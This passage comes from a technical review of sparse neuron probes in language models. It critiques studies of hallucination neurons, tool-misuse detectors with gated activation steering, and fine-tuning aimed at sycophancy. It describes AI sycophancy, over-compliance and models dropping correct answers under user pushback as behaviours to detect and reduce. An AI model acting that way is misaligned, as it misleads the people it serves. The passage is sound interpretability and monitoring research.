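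This rule optimises detection without favouring fewer neurons. Results from Ke and colleagues show that AUROC is a poor guide to the right number. They trained probes on all 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B at C = 0.5 and again at C = 0.05, a penalty ten times as strong. The AUROC for omitted calls was 1.000 both times, and with the stronger penalty it rose slightly for unnecessary calls (from 0.974 to 0.976) and invalid arguments (from 0.869 to 0.881). At C = 0.5, the probe for omitted calls used 393 neurons, although a separate search found that one or two were enough.

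Statisticians often handle such near-ties with the one-standard-error rule, which means picking the strongest penalty whose average score is within one standard error of the best. Suppose C = 1 gives an average AUROC of 0.80 with 300 neurons, C = 0.1 gives 0.79 with 40, and C = 0.01 gives 0.74 with five. If the five scores behind the best average have a standard deviation of 0.045, the standard error is 0.045/√5, or about 0.02. Any average above 0.78 is then close enough, so they would pick the probe with 40 neurons. This standard error is a rough estimate, because the five training sets overlap and their scores are not independent.

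Cavus and colleagues, who repeated the H-Neurons detection step, fixed C at 1.0, the default in the software library scikit-learn. A fixed value isn't optimised for anything, but nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. However, the same C can produce very different sparsity in another dataset. The neuron in the earlier CETT example had a gⱼ of 15 with 1,000 answers of each kind. With 50 of each, gⱼ would be only 0.75, below λ = 1, so the neuron would no longer get a nonzero weight on its own. The two to nine neurons that Cavus and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect the number of questions and the scale of the features.

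### Choosing neurons by suppressing them

For each value of C, Gao and colleagues train the probe, suppress the neurons with positive weights, and measure the model's performance on TriviaQA. They then choose the C that maximises the sum of that performance and the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

Suppose one value of C gives a probe with 79% accuracy, and the model answers 50% of the trivia questions correctly after suppression. A smaller C gives 76% and 60%. The sums are 129 and 136, so the rule selects the smaller C even though its probe detects hallucinations less well. Gao and colleagues want to avoid a set so small that it misses neurons involved in hallucination. They also want to avoid a set so large that it includes neurons the model needs for ordinary language, which detection accuracy alone would not reveal.

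Choosing neurons this way complicates the later intervention tests, which use the same neurons. The search has already rejected sets whose suppression harms trivia answers, so if suppressing the final set does little harm there, that is partly because the search selected for it. One of the later tests also uses some TriviaQA questions, to see whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it. The tests with false premises, misleading passages and harmful requests are less closely related to the selection rule. To give random neurons the same advantage, a fair comparison would draw many random sets and keep the one with the best trivia performance after suppression.

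### Budgets for tool-use failures

Ke and colleagues used an L1 search over raw activations to find the minimum number of neurons needed to detect each failure, which was one or two for omitted calls, two to 16 for unnecessary calls and about 128 for invalid arguments. The AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00 mentioned earlier come from larger detectors, which they trained on their shortlists of neurons with large writes. They rescaled each feature to the same variance and chose C from four values using AUROC and F1 on validation data.

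They also tested much smaller shortlists. A budget of K = 1 allows two lists, one chosen from the failures and one from the correct responses, each with as many neurons as the model has layers. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the lists overlap and together contain 41 to 55 distinct neurons. The table compares the counts and scores for this model.

| Failure | Minimum found (all models) | Neurons in the detector | AUROC of the detector | AUROC at K = 1 |
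|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted call | 1–2 | 29 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unnecessary call | 2–16 | 51 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Invalid arguments | about 128 | 330 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

For invalid arguments, a budget of K = 4, or 152 neurons, raises the AUROC to 0.841. The other models mostly follow the same pattern. At K = 1, their AUROCs range from 0.966 to 0.990 for unnecessary calls and from 0.764 to 0.825 for invalid arguments. The AUROCs for omitted calls vary more, and Gemma-3-4B's drops from 0.927 to 0.811 when the shortlist shrinks.

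A shorter list of candidate neurons sometimes works better. In Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the list from 16,587 neurons to 43 raised the AUROC for omitted calls from 0.895 to 0.972, perhaps because the longer list let the probe fit more noise. But very small differences in AUROC mean little. The test for unnecessary calls in Qwen3-4B had 36 prompts with failures and 119 without, which makes 4,284 pairs of one prompt from each group. The gap between 0.994 and 0.996 comes from about nine of those pairs.

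Part of the contrast between the failures may come from how Ke and colleagues set up the tests. For omitted and unnecessary calls, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept only prompts on which the model always failed or never did. They probed activations for these two failures at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. If the first token of the reply usually shows whether a call follows, a few neurons in the later layers could predict the failure by encoding that token. The results for omitted calls in Qwen3-4B fit this explanation, since a single-layer probe reaches an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 21 of 36. Invalid arguments were labelled call by call, so those data can include borderline cases, and single-layer probes for them score between 0.85 and 0.89 at every depth.

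The number of neurons needed can also depend on where in the text the activations are read. When Qwen3-1.7B writes out its reasoning before replying, a detector for unnecessary calls uses 38 neurons if it reads the end of the reasoning. If it reads an earlier position, it uses 714 neurons and still performs worse.

### Comparison with dense probes

Ke and colleagues also compared their detectors with dense probes, which can use every dimension of the residual stream. On Qwen3-4B, the sparse detector scored higher for both unnecessary calls (0.994 against 0.978) and invalid arguments (0.886 against 0.869). For invalid arguments, the dense probe had 92,160 inputs and the sparse detector used 330. A small neural network with 7,680 inputs, taken from the final layer at three points in the call, scored 0.856.

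The largest gap was on When2Tool, a benchmark that labels whether a question needs a tool. The sparse probe reached a test AUROC of 0.934 with 151 neurons, and the dense probe reached 0.880 with 94,720 inputs. Both were trained on only 900 prompts. The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.9998 on those prompts, so it had largely memorised them. Its lower test score therefore does not mean that the residual stream contains less information.

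These comparisons also do not isolate the effect of sparsity, because the two kinds of probe differ in their inputs as well as their penalties. A dense probe on the same neurons would be a cleaner test. The results do show that a detector can be small without losing accuracy, at least on these tasks.

### What a small number means

If a probe with four neurons works well on new examples, those four neurons are enough to predict the label on that kind of data. This doesn't show that the model stores the signal only in those four, because a very small probe would also work if the signal were present almost everywhere. Ke and colleagues drew ten random sets of 45 neurons from Qwen3-4B, with the same number in each layer as their chosen set. The random sets had an average AUROC of 0.989 for unnecessary calls, compared with 0.996 for the chosen neurons. The choice mattered more for invalid arguments,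 where the 152 chosen neurons scored 0.841 and the best of ten random sets of that size scored 0.825.

Another control checks whether random mixtures of neurons work as well as single neurons, in which case a small k would mean much less. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations in early layers of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate mixed all the neurons. The 50 best single neurons detected two-word terms better than the 50 best mixed coordinates, which suggests that the model tends to align these features with individual neurons.

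The smallest sufficient k can also be far below the number of neurons the model uses. A sparse probe tends to skip neurons that duplicate others, but the model may benefit from them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that later layers need a wide gap between a feature's presence and its absence, because signals from other features interfere. Producing that gap may take many more neurons than a classifier needs to classify the examples correctly.

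A large k is ambiguous too, as with the probe for athletes. The model may be using superposition, which means representing more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping sets of neurons. Or the label may require several properties at once, as in Gurnee and colleagues' example of a living female soccer player. If the model had a separate neuron for each of these properties, a probe with k = 3 would be accurate and a probe with k = 1 would be poor. Larger models may also divide a feature more finely. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A probe on the larger model would then need a higher k for the same label.

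The count also depends on whether the probe selects k neurons or k features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Gurnee and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders are meant to recover all of a model's features without labels, while a sparse probe is used to find one labelled feature. Computing a single autoencoder feature usually requires the whole activation vector, so a probe with five such features may depend on every neuron in the layer.

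## Would another run pick the same neurons?

An L1 probe trained again on slightly different data can pick a different set of neurons that works about as well. Many neurons in a language model carry overlapping information, and the L1 penalty gives little basis for choosing among them.

### Ties between similar neurons

Suppose neurons A and B have identical activations on every example, and their probe weights must sum to 1. The table compares three ways to divide that weight.

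| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three give every example the same score, so they fit the data equally well. Their L1 penalties are also equal, so the software may return any of them. A squared penalty differs between them, because putting a weight of a on A and 1 − a on B gives a penalty of a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.5.

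Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates cause almost the same problem. If B equals A plus a little noise, the probe picks whichever neuron fits the training labels slightly better, and changing a few examples can change which one that is. Scale can also determine the choice. If B's CETT is always 1% higher than A's, B needs only about 0.99 times A's weight to produce the same scores, so the L1 penalty leads the probe to pick B in every run, even though A carries exactly the same information.

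Statisticians knew about this problem before anyone probed language models. In slides about the elastic net, Zou notes that the L1 penalty alone tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, report that when the L1 and L2 penalties are combined, strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. For neurons, the elastic net's list would be longer than the L1 list and a better guide to where the signal is present.

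### Checking the hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues repeated the detection step of the H-Neurons study and also proposed five checks for claims that a behaviour is located in particular neurons. One is an intervention test. The other four need only activations and labels, and three of those can be run on a single dataset.

For each selected neuron, the researchers find the unselected neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with it. They also refit the probe on five bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the training examples, and compare which neurons are selected each time. Finally, they train a probe with a squared (L2) penalty, take as many of its top-ranked neurons as the L1 probe selected, and count how many neurons the two sets share.

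They compare lists using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight neurons with six in common contain ten different neurons, so their overlap is 6/10 = 0.6. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Neurons with an unselected partner above 0.7 | Mean overlap between refits | Neurons also at the top under L2 |
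|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have an unselected partner with a correlation above 0.7. Cavus and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if more than about 30% of selected neurons have such a partner, if the overlap between refits is below 0.7, or if fewer than half the selected neurons rank at the top under L2. All three datasets fail all three checks. They conclude that the L1 probe picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are rules of thumb without a principled basis, and each one has problems.

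The Jaccard cut-off is stricter than it looks, because two lists of equal length with an overlap of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their neurons. An overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the neurons recur, and 0.69 means about 82%. In short lists, a single neuron can change the overlap a lot. Two lists of four that differ in one neuron have an overlap of 0.6. Two random lists of ten neurons from a model with 348,160 would almost never share even one, so the selection is far from arbitrary, but a typical refit still replaces between a fifth and two fifths of the neurons.

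A correlation of 0.7 also means that one neuron accounts for only 49% of the other's variance. The selected neurons' strongest correlations ranged from 0.613 to 0.973, so some have a near-perfect substitute and others don't. The check also needs a baseline. Each selected neuron has almost 350,000 possible partners, and perhaps most neurons in the model have a partner that correlates with them above 0.7. Running the same check on randomly chosen neurons would settle this.

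The comparison with L2 adds little separate evidence, because correlation between neurons can produce a low score by itself. Suppose five near-identical neurons carry the strongest signal and need a total weight of 2, while three other neurons with weaker signals need weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. An L1 probe might pick one neuron from the group and the three others. An L2 probe gives each neuron in the group a weight of about 0.4, so its top four all come from the group. At most one of the L1 probe's four neurons is in the L2 top four, even if the L1 probe picks the same neurons on every run.

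### Changing only the random seed

Ke and colleagues found that probes can pick different neurons even when the data stay the same. In their study of tool misuse, they trained L1 probes twice on all 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B, changing only the solver's random seed, and compared the 100 neurons with the largest weights. Only 12% recurred for unnecessary calls, 36% for omitted calls and 61% for invalid arguments.

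The least repeatable list of neurons is therefore the one for a failure that a few dozen neurons can detect almost perfectly. Redundancy would explain both results. If many neurons carry the signal, many different small sets work well, with little difference in quality between them, and the program may stop at any of them. The amount of data probably matters too. The training set for unnecessary calls had 726 prompts, whereas the researchers had about 15,000 labelled calls for invalid arguments before they set some aside for testing.

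*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, by Snehit and Pujith Vaddi, reports a similar check for hallucination probes. Across 60 experiments with five seeds each, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.467, so a little under two thirds of a typical list recurred with another seed. The Vaddis take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. That is reasonable, because chance overlap would be close to zero, but more than a third of a typical list still depended on the seed.

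This instability makes it harder to compare lists for different behaviours. In Ke and colleagues' main fit, each pair of top-100 lists for the three tool failures shared one to three neurons, and with a stronger penalty they shared none. This small overlap is weak evidence that unnecessary calls involve a separate mechanism, because the list for unnecessary calls shares only 12 neurons with its own rerun. The evidence is stronger for invalid arguments, whose list shares 61 neurons with its rerun and only one or two with each of the other lists.

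Only a few neurons appear on the lists for both unnecessary and omitted calls, and their weights have opposite signs on the two lists. This could be explained by a single signal for calling a tool that is too strong when the model makes unnecessary calls and too weak when it omits needed ones. Two probes could detect the same signal through almost entirely different neurons.

### Random neurons as detectors

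If a signal is highly redundant, a probe trained on random neurons should also detect it. In the tool-use study, probes on random sets of thousands of neurons came within 0.011 AUROC of probes on the chosen ones. The table makes the same comparison for much smaller sets in Qwen3-4B, with ten random draws for each, again matched by layer.

| Failure | Neurons available to the probe | AUROC, chosen neurons | AUROC, random neurons: mean (range) |
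|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted call | 55 | 1.000 | 0.999 (0.995–1.000) |
| Unnecessary call | 45 | 0.996 | 0.989 (0.980–0.997) |
| Invalid arguments | 41 | 0.780 | 0.748 (0.703–0.793) |
| Invalid arguments | 152 | 0.841 | 0.801 (0.770–0.825) |

The choice of neurons matters mainly for invalid arguments, and even there the best random set of 41 beats the chosen one.

However, Ke and colleagues chose these neurons for the size of their writes, not for how well they predict the failure. The control therefore shows that neurons with large writes are hardly more useful for a detector than other neurons in the same layers. It doesn't test the neurons that an L1 probe would pick from the whole model. Gao and colleagues chose their H-Neurons that way, and these clearly outperformed random neurons. Other small sets might work just as well, though, because the comparison was only with random neurons.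 A more direct test would exclude the H-Neurons, train a new probe on the remaining neurons, and measure how much accuracy is lost.

### Related question sets

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected on different datasets. In Gemma-3-4B, the lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ have four neurons in common, the lists for TriviaQA and NQ-Open have one, and the lists for BioASQ and NQ-Open have none. The probes nevertheless transfer between datasets:

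| Trained on | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on BioASQ | AUROC on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open probe ranks biomedical answers fairly well, although it has no neurons in common with the BioASQ probe. The TriviaQA probe does slightly better on NQ-Open questions than the NQ-Open probe itself. Different neurons can evidently carry a shared signal. The decision threshold transfers less well. The NQ-Open probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ is 54%, barely above chance, so anyone using it there would have to set a new threshold.

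The researchers call the overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ highly significant, with a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. But that p-value assumes a random draw in which every neuron is equally likely, and an L1 probe on CETT tends to select neurons with large writes whatever the label. When Ke and colleagues ranked neurons only by the average size of their writes, the top-100 lists for different tool failures shared between 21 and 51 neurons. Some overlap between hallucination lists could arise in the same way.

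Closely related models provide further evidence. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appears on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ, so it is a good candidate for further tests. Gao and colleagues also applied their probes to the base versions of their six models, which had not been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The AUROC was above chance for every model and dataset, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. In most of the models, tuning changed the weights of the H-Neurons less than those of a typical neuron, which may be why the probes still worked.

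### Different domains

TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ all consist of factual questions, most with short answers. The Vaddis tested transfer between domains that differ much more. They used five models with three to eight billion parameters and took 1,000 questions from each of six domains: trivia, legal cases, financial news sentiment, school science, moral judgements, and code that may contain a security flaw. For each model, they trained a probe on each domain and tested it on all six. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five models.

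| Trained on | Trivia | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

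The average is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Every model has a gap, ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. The Vaddis conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

One objection is that they count every wrong answer as a hallucination. A model that labels a neutral financial sentence as positive, or misses a flaw in code, has made a mistake but hasn't invented a fact. They also label single answers, while Gao and colleagues kept only questions that the model got consistently right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a guessing model is right half the time, and its activations may hardly differ between lucky and unlucky guesses. This could explain why the code probe is poor even on code. But these tasks don't account for the gap, because without the financial and code domains, the averages in the table are still about 0.83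 within a domain and 0.60 across domains.

Answer format is a more serious complication. The probes transfer best between law and science, which the Vaddis attribute to structured reasoning in both. These are also the only two multiple-choice tests in the set, so the probes may be detecting how a model behaves when it is unsure which option to choose. The prompt format also affects how many neurons are selected. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the number selected on trivia from 131 to 55 in Nvidia's Nemotron-Mini-4B and raised it from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini.

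Format might also explain why some probes do worse than chance in a new domain. In Nemotron, the code probe has an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. The Vaddis interpret this as interference between the two domains, but the probe could instead be detecting mainly that the model has answered "yes". If most of the model's mistakes are "yes" on code and "no" on moral questions, such a probe would rank the moral answers backwards. The test had only 66 examples, though a score this low is unlikely to be chance. Some other tests are even smaller. Llama's moral test had 26 examples, and the trivia probe scored higher on it than the moral probe did (0.876 against 0.805).

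The study also defines CETT differently from H-Neurons, so it is not an exact test of that paper's findings. A probe that fails to transfer may have the right neurons but the wrong weights for the new domain. A researcher could check this by keeping the neurons selected in one domain and retraining only their weights on another.

These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, whose trivia-trained probes stayed above chance on web and biomedical questions. Those probes had to generalise only to new subjects, while most of the Vaddis' probes also had to generalise to a new task and answer format. Probes on other activations may also have difficulty with new tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title after testing probes with L1 and L2 penalties on tasks they were not trained on.

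### What it can mean for neurons to encode a behaviour

Researchers who say that certain neurons encode hallucination may mean only that the neurons are predictive, so a probe that reads them can rank new answers better than chance. The evidence supports this for short factual questions. They may also mean that the selection is stable, so refitting the probe picks the same neurons. This is partly true, since most of the neurons in the hallucination studies recur.

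Even if every run picks the same neurons, they may not be the only ones that would work. In the example where B's CETT was always 1% higher than A's, the probe would always select B, but A would work just as well. The high correlations and the transfer between probes with no neurons in common both suggest that many interchangeable neurons carry the hallucination signal. Whether different tasks share the same neurons is a separate question, and so far only a few neurons recur even between similar sets of questions.

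Neurons that predict a behaviour are enough for a monitor, provided that its developers test it on the kind of text it will encounter. Suppressing the behaviour by switching off those neurons is harder, because any substitutes the probe left out would still be active.

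## Does changing the selected neurons change the behaviour?

Neurons that predict a behaviour may not help produce it. The most direct test is activation scaling. Researchers multiply the selected neurons' activations by a fixed factor while the model runs and measure whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

If the factor is α, neuron j writes αmⱼvⱼ instead of mⱼvⱼ, and the output of its block becomes

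FFN(x) + (α − 1)mⱼvⱼ

A factor of 0 switches the neuron off, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 3 triples the neuron's output. Scaling has no effect at tokens where the neuron is inactive, whereas steering adds the same vector at every token. If a neuron adds its write vector on wrong answers and subtracts it on correct ones, a factor of 3 strengthens both effects.

Gao and colleagues argue that scaling a neuron by α multiplies its CETT by about α, because the neuron's write is tiny compared with the block's output. The approximation fails when the write is large. In the toy block from earlier, doubling the first neuron changes the output from (2, 1, 1) to (4, 1, 3), and the neuron's CETT falls from 1.15 to 1.11. The approximation is reasonable in real blocks because they have thousands of neurons.

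### Four tests of compliance

Gao and colleagues scaled the H-Neurons of six models by factors from 0 to 3. They suspected that models make up facts because they comply too readily with users' requests, so they measured compliance in four tests. FalseQA contains questions with a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and the compliance rate is the share that the model answers without correcting the premise. FaithEval supplies a passage containing fabricated facts and measures how often the model's answer follows it. In the third test, the user responds to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The fourth test measures how often the model goes along with harmful requests.

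Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor α in all four tests. The slope averaged about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 adds about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones, and switching the neurons off in a normal model lowers compliance by only about three points. Gao and colleagues infer that larger models are more robust, but a two-point gap between two groups of three models is weak evidence for that.

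The behaviours did not always increase steadily with the factor. On FalseQA, some models complied less at intermediate factors than at lower ones. Gemma-3-4B abandoned correct answers more often as the factor rose, then less often as it rose further. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the activations outside the range the model normally handles. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that reducing hallucination without making the model less helpful remains difficult.

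The paper nevertheless concludes that H-Neurons causally control over-compliance, but it reports no test in which the same number of random neurons are scaled. It uses random neurons only as a baseline for detection. The missing test matters because a damaged model can look compliant. It would overlook more false premises and more often replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Damage is a less likely explanation for the FaithEval result, because a damaged model should follow the supplied passage less reliably. But following the passage may not be over-compliance, since a user who supplies one may well want an answer based on it, and FaithEval scores such answers as correct.

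None of the four tests measures whether suppressing the H-Neurons reduces made-up answers to ordinary factual questions, the behaviour the probe learned to detect.

### Suppression in the replication

Cavus and colleagues came closer to testing this. They scaled the neurons their own probes had selected by 0, 1 and 2, and measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds. For comparison, they intervened on the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

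| | Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma-4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 9 | 7 |
| Accuracy, unmodified model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Accuracy, selected neurons off | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Accuracy, selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Accuracy, random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing the selected neurons had a statistically significant effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compared the suppressed model with the unmodified one. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether, among the questions that only one version answers correctly, one version is right more often than chance would explain. The p-values were below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, so suppression probably changed accuracy. The test doesn't show whether it changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons would.

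In Gemma, suppressing the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and suppressing the selected neurons lowered it by 2.4, a difference of five questions in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from suppressing the selected neurons. The paper doesn't report the spread of results for random neurons, so we can't tell from these figures whether the selected neurons have an unusual effect. A better test would suppress many random sets and see where the selected set's effect falls among theirs.

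The direction of the change also fits poorly with the original claim. If these neurons drive the model to make up answers, we might expect accuracy to rise without them, but it fell. The scoring could explain this. If Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect here, as they did in their training data, a more cautious model would lose points for correct answers it no longer gave and gain none for avoiding wrong ones. Counting refusals separately would settle this. But doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, so changing them seems to disturb the model generally rather than control hallucination.

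The small effects also fit the earlier evidence that the selected neurons have many substitutes.

### Steering with thousands of neurons

Ke and colleagues had the same problem with tool misuse. When they intervened on the neurons with the largest probe weights, they could not distinguish the effect from that of their controls (p = 0.238), so they stopped using the probe to decide what to change.

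They turned instead to their much larger shortlists of neurons with large writes. In Qwen3-4B, the shortlist for unnecessary calls has 13,440 neurons. In each layer, they add up the writes of the shortlisted neurons, average this sum over correct responses and over failures, and subtract:

d = (mean write on correct responses) − (mean write on failures)

The vector d is a mean difference restricted to the shortlist, and it does not use the probe weights. Each layer has its own d, which the researchers rescale to length one. While the model runs, they add a scaled copy of d to the output of the feed-forward block at the last token of the prompt and the first five tokens of the reply. A strength of 0.2 means the added vector is a fifth as long as the block's average output.

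Steering along these directions at a strength of 0.1 reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of unnecessary calls on prompts that offered no tool from 53.4% to 11.4%. Directions built the same way from random neurons gave a rate of 58.0%. Steering the opposite way raised the rate to as much as 88.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering reduced the rate of calls to an irrelevant tool from 22.8% to 10.1%, compared with 20.1% for random neurons. Steering in either direction did not affect invalid arguments, so the method can only warn of them.

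The contrast with random neurons is less sharp when the random draw is repeated. At a strength of 0.2, five random sets in Qwen3-4B lowered the overall rate of unnecessary calls from 27.1% to an average of 16.7%. The standard deviation was 12 points, so some of the sets must have steered fairly well. Ke and colleagues point out that random neurons in the same layers can carry part of the difference between failures and correct responses. The selected set was still far more effective, lowering the rate to 0.6%.

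The directions also have the serious side effect of changing how readily the model calls tools in general. At the same strength, Qwen3-4B's rate of correct calls on prompts that required a tool dropped from 75.6% to 51.1%. The direction against omitted calls raised that rate to 91.1%, but also raised the rate of unnecessary calls to 57.6%.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Ke and colleagues reduce this side effect by steering only when a sparse detector predicts an error. Before the model starts its reply, one detector estimates the probability of an unnecessary call. If the estimate is above 0.7, the program adds the direction that discourages calls. Otherwise, a second detector estimates the probability of an omitted call. If that estimate is above 0.7, the program adds the direction that encourages calls. If neither estimate is above 0.7, the model runs as usual. In Qwen3-4B, about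 30% of the test prompts led to steering.

Averaged over six models, the rate of unnecessary calls fell from 0.131 to 0.026, and the rate of correct calls on prompts that required a tool rose from 0.689 to 0.831. The table gives three rates for each model: without steering, with gated steering, and with the same gate but a random direction.

| Model | Unnecessary calls | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
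| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.096 / 0.011 / 0.107 | 0.867 / 0.978 / 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.271 / 0.034 / 0.056 | 0.756 / 0.911 / 0.800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.051 / 0.006 / 0.023 | 0.956 / 0.978 / 0.978 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.215 / 0.017 / 0.147 | 0.791 / 0.860 / 0.814 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.117 / 0.052 / 0.119 | 0.685 / 0.751 / 0.637 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.035 / 0.034 / 0.030 | 0.078 / 0.508 / 0.052 |

Gated steering never made either rate worse, which is an improvement over steering on every prompt. The average gain in correct calls is less representative, because Gemma-3-4B accounts for half of it. Across the other models, gated steering raises the average from 0.811 to 0.896. The tests are also small. Qwen3-4B's improvement from 0.756 to 0.911 comes from seven more correct calls on the 45 prompts that required a tool. The researchers report no confidence intervals. They count a call as correct if it uses the right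 tool and includes the required argument fields, even if their values are wrong.

Both the timing and the direction contribute to the effect. When Ke and colleagues steered the same number of prompts in Qwen3-4B but shuffled which ones, the rates were 0.243 and 0.711, close to those of the unsteered model or worse. A random direction with the real gate achieved about nine tenths of the reduction in unnecessary calls in that model, though it recovered fewer correct ones. In Llama it did not help. Each control is a single draw, and the spread among random sets in the earlier test suggests that another draw could give quite different results.

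A simple software check for whether the prompt lists a tool could also block 47 of Qwen3-4B's 48 unnecessary calls, because those prompts offered none. The check would miss nearly all of Llama's unnecessary calls, which went to a tool that was available but irrelevant. Gated steering reduced the rate of such calls from 22.8% to 9.6%, while correct calls became more common.

A better detector would not help Qwen3-4B much. A perfect gate would steer only the prompts that the unsteered model gets wrong. With it, the rate of unnecessary calls would be 0.006 and the rate of correct calls would still be 0.911. The remaining omitted calls are cases where steering fails.

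Ke and colleagues also used the same direction, without recomputing it, to try to reduce unnecessary tool calls on the When2Tool benchmark. At a strength of 0.4, it lowered the rate of unnecessary calls by 18.5 points more than a random direction did, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points. They interpret this as transfer of a general tendency to call tools. They make a causal claim only about the directions and do not say that any individual neuron is necessary.

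### Retraining the selected weights

One can also retrain the part of the model that a probe picked out, rather than change activations while the model runs. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues did this in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained a linear probe on sparse-autoencoder features to tell sycophantic replies from others. They then used the autoencoder's decoder to map the probe's weights back to the coordinates of the feed-forward block's input, and selected the roughly 3% of coordinates with the largest weights.

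Next, they trained the models on non-sycophantic answers to prompts that invite sycophancy. They updated only the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to the selected coordinates, by setting all other gradients to zero. They also penalised KL divergence from the original model's output to limit other changes in behaviour.

The paper calls the selected coordinates neurons, but its description implies that they are coordinates of the block's input and output, not hidden units. The correction is therefore less local than it sounds, because every hidden unit reads from and writes to all these coordinates, and the training can slightly alter each one.

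The table shows how often the models preferred the sycophantic answer, in percent, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

In both models, sycophancy fell on two of the sets and rose on the third, although the paper's text describes a decrease on all three. In other tests, both models adjusted their position less to match the user's, but they accepted delusional statements slightly more often. The smaller model, which scored about 50%, may have stopped taking the user's opinion into account, but a model that chose between the two answers at random would get the same score. The paper reports no test of general ability that could distinguish between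 these explanations.

It is also unclear how much the choice of coordinates mattered. O'Brien and colleagues did not retrain randomly chosen coordinates for comparison, but they repeated the procedure with a probe on the raw activations. That probe's largest weights were on quite different coordinates, yet the scores on all three sets of questions moved in the same direction as before in both models. The training data may therefore account for more of the result than the choice of coordinates.

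### Why a large probe weight can have little effect

An activation can predict a model's output well and still be useless for controlling it. Suppose that two activations, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every prompt, and that the model's output equals x₂. A probe that reads only x₁ predicts the output perfectly with a weight of 1, but raising x₁ alone doesn't change the output. The effect can even have the opposite sign from the probe's weight. If the output is 2x₂ − x₁, the weight is still 1, but raising x₁ alone by one unit lowers the output by one. An L1 probe is especially prone to this problem because it may select one of two correlated neurons while the model uses the other.

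The intervention's effect depends on the gradient of the output, written ∇F, which gives the change in the output per small change in each activation. For a small change Δ,

change in output ≈ Δ · ∇F

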